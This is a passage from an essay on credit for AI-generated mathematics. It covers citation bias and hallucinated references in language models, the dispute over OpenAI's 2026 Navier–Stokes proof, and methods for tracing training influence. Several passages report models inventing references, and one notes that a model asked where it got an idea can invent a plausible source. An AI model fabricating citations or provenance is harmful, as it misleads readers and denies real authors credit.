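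The systems in this study are now old, and they generated research ideas rather than proving theorems, so 24 per cent is a poor estimate for the manuscripts of October 2026. But rewording an idea and leaving out the reference, which hid the sources in these documents, would hide them just as well in a proof.

Language models tend to favour highly cited papers when they suggest references. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Andres Algaba and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers without a search tool. Many of the 274,951 references it suggested didn't exist. Those that did were relevant to the papers, but had more citations than the papers' actual references. In an earlier experiment on machine learning papers, the same group found that the preference for highly cited work remained after they allowed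 for a reference's age, venue, title length and number of authors.

This is the Matthew effect again, in a stronger form. Suppose two equally useful papers have 900 and 100 citations. If authors pick references at random from existing lists, as in Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, the better-known paper gets 90 per cent of new citations. If a language model instead chose in proportion to the square of the citation count, the better-known paper would get nearly 99 per cent. (I chose the square for illustration, and nobody has measured the true exponent.) The models had one advantage over people in that they cited the papers' own authors less often.

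A search tool should reduce the problem, because the model no longer has to remember a paper to cite it. Some of the problem would remain if the search engine also ranked results by citations.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Yusuke Sakai and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from three leading conferences on language processing and found nearly 300 from 2024 and 2025 that cite at least one work that doesn't exist. Most of these papers were from 2025. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 (roughly 1 per cent) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

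Some papers contain invented references, apparently because their human authors let a model write part of the reference list and didn't check it. An invented reference takes credit from a real author only if a real source should have been in its place. In one respect it does less harm than an omission, because a reader who looks it up will discover the mistake.

### Human authors miss sources too

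OpenAI's spokesperson appealed to the standards that mathematicians apply to each other, which allow for many mistakes. Hinton and his co-authors missed the earlier inventors of backpropagation, and Cao and Zhu overlooked Kleiner and Lott's argument. Hidden citations are common in physics. Nearly all researchers would be guilty of misconduct if every uncredited idea counted as misconduct.

This is a good reason not to assume bad intent, but it doesn't excuse a company from searching. Colleagues forgive a missed source because no one can read everything and a thorough search takes weeks. A company with a powerful language model can search with far less effort. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Igor Pak of UCLA said ChatGPT was "fantastic in finding the right references", because it can search by meaning and Google Scholar can't. Google's Gemini found a passing remark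 in a 1981 paper that solved Erdős problem 1089, although the paper's author hadn't realised it. A company that spends $2,000 on finding ten proofs can afford to spend the same amount looking for their sources.

Finding earlier work may be harder than the successes with Erdős problems suggest. Sawhney asked whether anyone had answered a precise question, but Miller's argument was one step in a proof of something else, so a search for earlier bounds on sphere packing might not find it. To credit such steps, someone has to identify the ideas the proof most depends on and search for each separately. A model can help with all of this, but its users have to decide which ideas are distinctive enough to need a source.

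A specialist who remembers the earlier work can still catch what they miss, as when Ananth recognised Broadbent's encryption scheme in the model's proposal. OpenAI's October manuscripts covered most areas of mathematics, so the company probably had no such specialist for many of them.

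## Who deserves credit for the 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations?

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, said that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, released on 8 September 2026, at first didn't mention Diego Córdoba or Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

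### Four statements and one loophole

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *ν* its viscosity, then

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

The term *ν*Δ*u* is friction, which evens out differences in speed, and *f* is an outside force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can blow up, meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time.

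The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for this problem since 2000, and a proof of any one of four statements would settle it. Statement A is that a fluid in unlimited space never blows up if no outside force acts on it. Statement C is that it can blow up, for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force. A smooth force has no jumps or kinks, and neither do its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on. C isn't the exact opposite of A, because only C allows a force, so both could be true. Statements B and D are the same as A and C, but for a space that repeats itself, like a game screen where whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left.

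The problem is hard because the force has to be smooth. Otherwise, anyone could write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the force. For example, suppose that *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1, in the much simpler equation *x*′ = *x*² − *x* + *f*. Then *x*′ and *x*² both equal 1/(1 − *t*)² and cancel, which leaves *f* = *x*. This force is much smaller than the two cancelled terms near *t* = 1, but it also becomes infinite there, so it isn't smooth.

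Most experts had been working on the version without a force, and some think the version with one is a loophole. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who accepts that OpenAI settled the Clay problem but says "the most important problem is unsolved". Córdoba considers a force natural, since every fluid we know of is under one. But nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force.

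### The forcing programme

Since 2013, most attempts to show that fluids can blow up had relied on computers to simulate a likely case and then control the errors. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, developed methods that did not require a computer. By 2023, he and Córdoba had proved that a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can blow up under a rough force.

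The proof builds the flow in layers, each a finer ripple than the last and amplified by the flow already in place. No single layer blows up, but infinitely many of them together do. Each layer needs a smooth force, and infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose that layer *k* needs a force of sin(2^*k* *x*)/2^*k*. The maximum force halves with each layer, so the total never exceeds 1. But the slope of each force still reaches 1, however fine the layer is, so the sum of the slopes doesn't converge and the total force isn't smooth.

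Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng then extended the method to the Navier–Stokes equations with a much weaker form of viscosity. According to Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, the force this extension needed has first derivatives in space but not necessarily second ones. Proving statement C this way still required a smooth force and full-strength viscosity.

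Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made the force smooth for the Euler equations. They worked on the programme for about a year with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster wrote that progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained the result for Euler and a related set of equations. They had a Lean check a week later. He called the first model-generated proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair planned to spend weeks on a readable version. Instead they published just before midnight on 7 September, because word of their work had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, calling it "AI slop". He credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the programme's basic idea, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

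### Eighty-eight hours

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's own account. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had a promising new model in training, so they tried it on all the unsolved ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

The staff also set some easier problems. One group of nearly 100 agents surprised them by proving, in about 50 hours, that the Euler equations can blow up with no force. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect each group's best ideas for the others, and switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available. The group that succeeded had about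 10,000 agents. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have supplied a step of the argument. But people chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when to pass ideas between groups. We can't tell from the company's account whether the agents would have succeeded without this guidance.

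The proof describes a thin, spinning column of fluid that shrinks as it speeds up. If *τ* is the time left before the blowup, the column's radius shrinks like *τ*^(1/2), its height like *τ*^(1/2 − *h*), and its speed grows like *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a small positive number. Its energy is roughly its volume times the square of its speed, or

*τ*^(3/2 − *h*) × *τ*^(−1 − 2*h*) = *τ*^(1/2 − 3*h*),

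which shrinks to zero as long as *h* is below 1/6 (the proof uses an *h* below 1/100). So the fluid can become infinitely fast without infinite energy. On its own, the column would need an infinite force in the ring of fluid around it. The proof adds small waves there, which the spinning flow amplifies until viscosity damps them. The waves carry momentum across the ring and cancel the infinite part of the force, and further corrections make the rest smooth.

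| Result | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 | Euler | Rough |
| Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng | Navier–Stokes, weaker viscosity | Rough |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, August 2026 | Euler | Smooth |
| OpenAI, early September 2026 | Euler | None |
| OpenAI, 5 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, by late November 2026 | Navier–Stokes | None |

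The last row comes from *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a second paper by Lei and Ren, the same two mathematicians at Fudan University. They mention that Alpöge and Buckmaster have announced a blowup without any force, using a flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Silvestre called this version of the problem the most important. Such a blowup would make statement A false and also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth.

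### The talks of 6 September

After the Lean check finished, Bubeck texted Alpöge that an internal model had proved the Navier–Stokes result "with very little human input" and that the academic accolades should go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI had believed a rumour that the pair had solved the same problem. Bubeck and a colleague then spoke to Buckmaster twice that afternoon, without Alpöge, and learned that the pair's result was about the Euler equations.

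Buckmaster published his account first. He wrote that OpenAI made two proposals. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He said Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship", and that things would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work at Anthropic. Buckmaster turned down both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result that way. He reported that the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", followed by a remark that OpenAI didn't have to be nice.

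Live Science reports that Bubeck first called the allegations "false and inflammatory". In a longer reply on 8 September, he said he had never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He said his comment about Anthropic was about the idea that Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he thought an employee of a rival company shouldn't write. He said the call turned hostile when Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he then asked why anyone would risk their career over them. He apologised for this "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had taken it back immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his staff had acted with integrity.

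The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggested. In both, OpenAI offered Buckmaster a part in writing up its proof but left Alpöge out because of his employer. Bubeck also accepts that he made a remark about Buckmaster's career. Live Science took the dispute over authorship to be about the pair's own paper, but Buckmaster's statement mentions it straight after the proposal for the Navier–Stokes paper, so he may have meant that one. The main remaining disagreement is whether the career remark was a threat. Nobody has published a recording, and no independent body has investigated.

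Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about whether Buckmaster and Alpöge were acting for themselves. Buckmaster described a personal collaboration with no official involvement by either employer. Bubeck said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

OpenAI's offer was strange by the usual rules of authorship. Neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had contributed to OpenAI's proof or even seen it, so they could have earned credit for explaining it but not for finding it. Leaving Alpöge out would not have denied him any credit he had earned, but he had as good a claim as Buckmaster to whatever OpenAI was offering.

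### The missing references

The first version of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* has 16 references, including works by Leonhard Euler and Claude-Louis Navier and a 2019 paper by Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol. None is to work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa or Zheng. The mathematician Emily Riehl noticed that the file had changed on the day of the announcement. Riehl (2026) put the change at 19:09 GMT, based on her memory and an internet archive, and said the original was a page shorter and didn't cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

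In the revised version, references 6 to 8 are to the three founders of the programme. In the earlier version, those numbers belonged to a 2003 paper on when solutions stay smooth, Euler's original paper, and Fefferman's description of the problem. The list is alphabetical, and the three new entries would have been numbers 5 to 7 if nothing else had been added before them, so OpenAI probably added at least one other reference earlier in the list.

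OpenAI fixed the omission within a day, which is quick by academic standards. But the names of the people who founded this line of work weren't hard to find. Buckmaster had publicly credited them about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and their papers were the best-known work on blowups with an outside force.

The first version did cite earlier research on the waves, covering how ripples grow in a spinning flow and how oscillations can supply a missing force. So whoever wrote the reference list, human or machine, looked for the sources of the proof's techniques and not for the people who had made its general approach look promising.

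### How similar are the proofs?

OpenAI said that its proofs and those of Alpöge and Buckmaster "differ significantly". It also pointed out that even the Euler results differed, because its own used no force. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams "relied heavily" on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's and Quanta's statements can both be true, because OpenAI was comparing the two teams' proofs and Quanta was describing the earlier work that both teams used. But if both teams' proofs came from the programme that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa founded, we might expect them to resemble each other.

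The best evidence on how OpenAI's proof relates to other work is from Lei and Ren, who worked through its argument in detail and claimed no original contribution in their first two papers on it. They group the constructions of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng with those of Alpöge and Buckmaster. These constructions and OpenAI's all amplify small ripples and allow a smooth force, but the speed becomes infinite in different ways. In that group, the flow built so far amplifies finer and finer layers. In OpenAI's construction, a collapsing column makes the speed infinite, and the amplified waves only supply the momentum that the column lacks.

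This supports OpenAI's claim that its proof is different, and it suggests that "relied heavily" is too strong for the details of OpenAI's argument. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the founders' papers. They could still have got the idea of using a force from those papers and then found their own way to make it work.

Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society called the solution a milestone in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) and said that it followed "a strategy closely related to" the one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. The society also mentioned Alpöge and Buckmaster's recent progress and said it was worrying that other researchers couldn't use OpenAI's model.

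### From "cannot rule out" to "impossible"

The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had seen those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. He then wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before they published it. It added that, while unlikely, "we cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", points out that a conversation can lose its author's name and still contain an original strategy, but warns against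 speaking of plagiarism or theft without more evidence.

According to Smithsonian magazine, OpenAI later said more definitely that it was "impossible" for anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, the most valuable thing in the drafts, but not the earlier months, when the pair were mostly working through published papers and improving preliminary results.

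There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the pair's work, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's denial, and for many researchers that is the main problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the question as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

### Is knowing that a route works a contribution?

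OpenAI's staff say they started because of a rumour, and Altman has confirmed this. The rumour was wrong, since the pair had not solved a Millennium problem, but it may still have been useful, because a rumour can change a company's decision to attempt a proof even if it contains no mathematics. Suppose a company values a proof at $20 million and an attempt costs $3 million. If it thinks the chance of success is 5 per cent, an attempt is worth $1 million on average, less than it costs, so the company won't try. If a rumour convinces it that the chance is 50 per cent, an attempt is worth $10 million on average, so it goes ahead.

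A more specific hint would have helped more. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI focused on forcing only after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says it gave all four statements to different agents, and it has not said that the rumour mentioned a force. Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, two days before the agents finished, but the email as he published it doesn't mention fluids or forces. The talks on 6 September came too late to help. We can't establish when OpenAI turned to forcing unless it releases its dated prompts.

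Even if OpenAI did get such a hint, much of it was already public, in statement C on the Clay Institute's website and in the founders' papers. The hint would only have added confidence that an AI system could complete the remaining steps. That seems to deserve an acknowledgement, which OpenAI more or less gave by describing the rumour in its announcement. It doesn't amount to authorship, because the agents still had to find the proof. OpenAI also had a much better model than before and would probably have tried it on the Millennium problems eventually, so the rumour may have affected only the timing.

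In the essay, the Belgian researcher raises a different objection, about fairness. A company that hears that a small team is close can put thousands of agents on the same problem within hours. If that becomes normal, researchers will have good reason to keep quiet about promising work, as Tartaglia did with the cubic equation.

### Does computing power earn credit?

Under the priority rule, a proof that took 10,000 agents earns the same credit as one worked out by hand. Astronomers get credit for what they see through expensive telescopes, even though one could say they bought their results, as some people think OpenAI did.

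But a telescope doesn't choose where to look or work out what it has seen. The people who built OpenAI's model deserve a great deal of credit for building it, but that is a different achievement from understanding fluids. If we treat them as toolmakers, they should get credit for the tool, much as McCune did for EQP. OpenAI's manuscript names only the company as author, so readers can't tell who did which part.

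Scarcity makes it harder to judge what computing power is worth. Suppose the proof needed the founders' idea and one powerful model, and two companies had suitable models. The Shapley value then gives the idea 2/3 of the credit and each model 1/6. If only one company has such a model, the idea and the model get 1/2 each. So a company could triple its share by being the only one with access, even though its model did the same work. This is a good reason not to treat a contribution as deeper just because nobody else could afford it, and another reason to take the European Mathematical Society's complaint about access seriously.

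It isn't clear that computing was the scarce resource. With far less of it, Alpöge and Buckmaster were already close to proving the weaker-viscosity version with a smooth force. They believed they had a proof but hadn't finished checking it in Lean. They might have reached statement C in a few months, but as with Selberg's later proof of the prime number theorem, that would show only what they could have done.

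### What is owed to the founders?

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim to credit for Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result. Buckmaster said plainly that he and Alpöge had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, and the new construction has the same layers as the earlier one. The debt is like Perelman's to Hamilton, and Buckmaster acknowledged it in much the same way as Perelman did.

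Their claim on OpenAI's proof is weaker but still substantial. They had spent years on a version of the problem that most experts ignored, and showed that an outside force could produce blowups that nobody had produced without one. Under the rule that AGMAI later recommended, OpenAI owed them a citation even if its agents never opened their papers. Whether it owed them more depends on how much the agents took from those papers, which could be determined only from the agents' logs.

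The Clay Institute's rules allow for solutions that rely on earlier work. According to a rule quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, the institute considers whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution". If it does, the institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or include its author in the award. The same user imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but it might be hard to argue that OpenAI's proof depends crucially on their work, because the mechanism is so different. Alpöge and Buckmaster have an even weaker claim under this rule, because their Euler papers came out only 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement and after OpenAI's agents had finished.

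The Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), three days after OpenAI's, that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process for assigning credit was "deliberately unhurried". Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar, and that at least two years must then pass while mathematicians come to accept it. Nobody can therefore win the prize before September 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute announced no decision and said that the principles behind the rules remained valid.

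OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. If the institute accepts that statement C is proved, it could give the money to the founders, to Alpöge and Buckmaster for their proof without a force, or to nobody. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster, but that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

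## Can anyone trace what an AI system's result came from?

Earlier work can get into an AI system's result through its training text, through documents it looks up while working, or through what its user and other agents tell it. The logs of OpenAI's agents could show whether they opened Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, but not what the model had learned from those papers in training.

### Three routes

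| Route | Record it leaves | Who usually has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The collection of training documents | The company, or anyone in the case of a few open models |
| Documents looked up | A log of searches and opened pages | Whoever runs the agents |
| Prompts and messages | The transcript | The user and the company, or only the company if it ran the agents itself |

Training leaves the least useful record of where a result came from. Each document slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but nobody can tell from the finished weights which document changed what. The training documents show only what the model could have learned from. A log of opened pages is better evidence because it shows when an agent opened a particular paper. A transcript also shows what the user supplied and what the model added.

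OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may have drawn on all three. OpenAI reports that while solving the problem, the agents read stored web pages, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Reading that much text at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 740 years, so people would need software to search it even if OpenAI published it all.

Ideas can also move from one route to another. An unpublished draft that a mathematician pastes into a chatbot prompt may later become training text. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but excludes business products by default. OpenAI also passed ideas between its groups of Navier–Stokes agents, so an agent could use an idea from a 2023 paper that only an agent in another group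 had opened.

### Influence functions

Training-data attribution means estimating which training documents influenced a model's output. One method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the output becomes less likely. Doing that for every document would take too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, to estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

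A model's loss on a text is a number that is high when the model finds the text unlikely. Write *θ* for the weights, *L*(*z*) for the loss on a training document *z*, and *f* for the loss on the output. If *z* counts slightly more in training, *f* changes at the rate

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) lists how much the loss on *z* would rise if you increased each weight a little. Training lowers the loss, so giving *z* more emphasis pushes the weights the other way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average loss over all the training documents curves as the weights change. Where the loss is nearly flat, *z* can move the weights a long way, but where it curves sharply, *z* can hardly move them, because even a small move would raise the average loss a lot. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the push into a shift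 in the weights, and the gradient ∇*f*(*θ*) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the output. A negative result means that *z* makes the output more likely.

In a toy example, a model has a single weight *θ* and three training documents, the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)², so training sets *θ* to the average, 3, and *H* is 1. If the output is 5, the gradient of its loss is 3 − 5 = −2. For the document 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence is −(−2)(−3) = −6, and counting the 6 more heavily in training makes the output more likely. For the document 1, the gradient is 3 − 1 = 2 and the influence is −(−2)(2) = +4, so counting the 1 more heavily makes the output less likely.

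The formula predicts that a second copy of the 6 would lower the loss on the output by 2 (the influence divided by the number of documents). The loss would fall by only about 1.2, because the formula treats a curve as a straight line. This error shrinks when there are billions of documents and one more copy hardly matters. More seriously, the formula assumes training has reached the lowest possible loss, but companies stop before that. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as describing small adjustments to the finished model, not the result of retraining it from the start.

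The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for 52 billion weights it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with a few million.

Every training document still needs its own gradient. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that ranking all the documents for a single output takes about as much computing as training the model did. They examined a sample of 5 million documents instead. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers,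 which they could store and reuse. This let them search all 160 billion tokens of the training text for a model with 8 billion weights.

### Influence is not the same as a source

Ruis and colleagues tested two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For each answer they ranked the 5 million documents by influence. The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others too, and the top documents often explained the method or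 contained code for it.

So the models seem to have learned a procedure from many documents, and to have depended less on any one of them than they did when recalling facts. If research proofs work the same way, a list of influential documents might contain thousands of papers that each mattered very little. But a slope calculation is very different from a research proof, and these models are old and small by current standards.

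Chang and colleagues found that the most influential passages often didn't state the fact in question, and some merely mentioned similar names. An ordinary word search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test. They trained one small model on a full set of text and a second on the same text without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned it, they knew which sentences were responsible and could check whether influence functions picked them out. For one pattern, as in "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences were the right kind. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent, and many of the other sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without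 France. For words like "himself", the figure was 30 per cent with the best influence method and 100 per cent with a word search. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that using such scores to pay authors could be unfair.

Even perfect estimates of influence would be a poor guide to credit. If 500 textbooks explain the same method, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so each gets a score near zero, like a single structure in the Protein Data Bank. Influence functions also estimate what a model learned from, which is often not the work that introduced the idea. If a model learned the fast Fourier transform from lecture notes, the estimates would show the influence of the notes, not of Gauss, who had the idea first.

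*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from a model's output, adjusts the model towards and away from it, and measures which training documents' losses change. The paper still calls attribution a fundamental open problem. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model that lets people link each token it produces to learned patterns, but its designers can't yet trace whole passages or documents this way.

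### Searching for the same words

It is much easier to check whether an output shares wording with the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool compares an answer with all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds.

OLMoTrace can search quickly because it sorts the training text beforehand, in effect listing every position in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To look up a phrase, it opens the list in the middle, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats with the remaining half. Searching 4.6 trillion positions this way takes only about 42 steps. OLMoTrace finds the longest exact match starting at each point in the answer, keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents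 for each. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the researchers' tests, it keeps 23 matches.

This works very well on copied text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool that returned the right document for 357 of 360 passages taken from known documents. The other three passages each appeared in more than ten documents.

OLMoTrace looks for matching text, so it works badly when someone changes the words. "Let *G* be a finite group acting on a set *X*" and "Suppose a finite group *H* permutes the points of *Y*" mean the same thing but have only the words "a finite group" in common. Code shows the problem clearly, because renaming every variable doesn't change what a program does. In the tests in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on snippets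 longer than 15 tokens whose variables had been renamed. Each new name broke up the matching text, and the short pieces left appeared in many unrelated documents.

A match can also mean very little. Liu and colleagues found that one line of an OLMo model's calculation for a competition problem appeared word for word in the training data. The line stated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and nobody would cite the matching document for that. The researchers warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

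### Did the model reason or copy?

Suppose a model produces a correct proof that nobody recognises. It may have worked out the proof, or it may have reworded one from a forgotten thesis in another language. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders can't tell which. They would have to search the training data, which the major commercial developers don't release. They would also need the transcript to see how much the user contributed, and a list of failed attempts to see how selectively the reported result was chosen. They may not be able to repeat the experiment, because companies keep updating their models.

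The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if evidence could refute it. Mossel concludes that current claims of AI reasoning fail this test. Users can also unintentionally make the problem worse by announcing that a result is new after reading in a model's output that a search found no earlier proof.

Mossel proposes that anyone who attributes a discovery to an AI system should make four things public:

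- *T*, the code used to train the model
- *D*, the full training data, in searchable form
- *A*, the model's architecture and weights
- *P*, the complete record of prompts and responses

Mossel thinks *D* is probably the most important, and names IBM's Granite models as a rare case where the developer has released *T*, *D* and *A*.

Outsiders can sometimes refute a claim of novelty without any of this. Bloom did this by pointing out that GPT-5 had found published solutions to the Erdős problems, not new ones. Access to the training data wouldn't always show where a result came from, either. Ruis and colleagues had that access and still had to estimate which documents had mattered. And finding a proof in the data wouldn't show that the model had copied it, since the model could have worked out the proof without using that source.

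The best reply to Mossel is to give models problems that have no published solution. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes their more formal test of four AI systems. Famous problems provide even better evidence, because number theorists, for example, would have known about any proof of the Riemann hypothesis published before November 2026.

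This shows that language models do more than retrieve finished results, but it leaves much of the question about credit open. The sphere-packing bounds that OpenAI announced in August were new, but their proof depended on an argument from Miller's 2016 paper. A model can reason its way to a new theorem and use someone else's idea without credit in the same proof.

Mossel also suggests comparing how models perform on old and new knowledge. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse on research tasks from papers published after their models' training data ended. But it used only 30 papers, and the tasks from the newer ones may have been harder.

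In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers disguised the material instead. They asked a fairly small model to choose between two rival explanations in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with made-up ones, about the same as guessing. The researchers took this as a sign of recall. But the model also got 83 per cent on the invented episodes before the names changed, which it can't have remembered, so meaningful names probably helped in other ways too.

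A cleaner test would use a model that was never trained on the later discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained only on text from before a chosen date. The researchers checked for leaks by testing the models on 2,344 historical events, since any knowledge of events after that date must have come from later text. If a model without leaks worked out a theorem from 1930, nobody could say it had copied the 1930 paper.

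### What to write down

Most disclosures fall far short of Mossel's rules. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a reader who suspects that an AI system wrote an entire paper. Its author disclosed only that AI had helped, which is too vague to confirm or rule out the suspicion.

*Long runs of integers with small prime factors* (2026) does much better. It gives the date, the exact version of Claude and the contents of the prompt, which included excerpts from an earlier proof and from an AI-generated preprint. It identifies the main new idea that came from the model, and says that the author checked the argument line by line and rewrote it. Readers can tell quite precisely what the author and Claude each contributed, but neither they nor the author can find out whether Claude's idea came from a paper in its training data. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026)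 recommends that authors say so in the paper when they can't attribute a result properly.

When agents produce a result, the most useful thing to record is where each important idea first appears. In the Navier–Stokes logs, someone could find the first message that describes the collapsing column of fluid and check which pages that agent and its informants had opened before it was written. If one of them had just read a paper with a similar construction, that would be good evidence that the idea owed something to the paper. If not, the idea might still have come from training. The record should also include people's searches for earlier sources, even those that found nothing, and the number of failed attempts. Asking the model afterwards where it got an idea is no substitute, because it can invent a plausible source.

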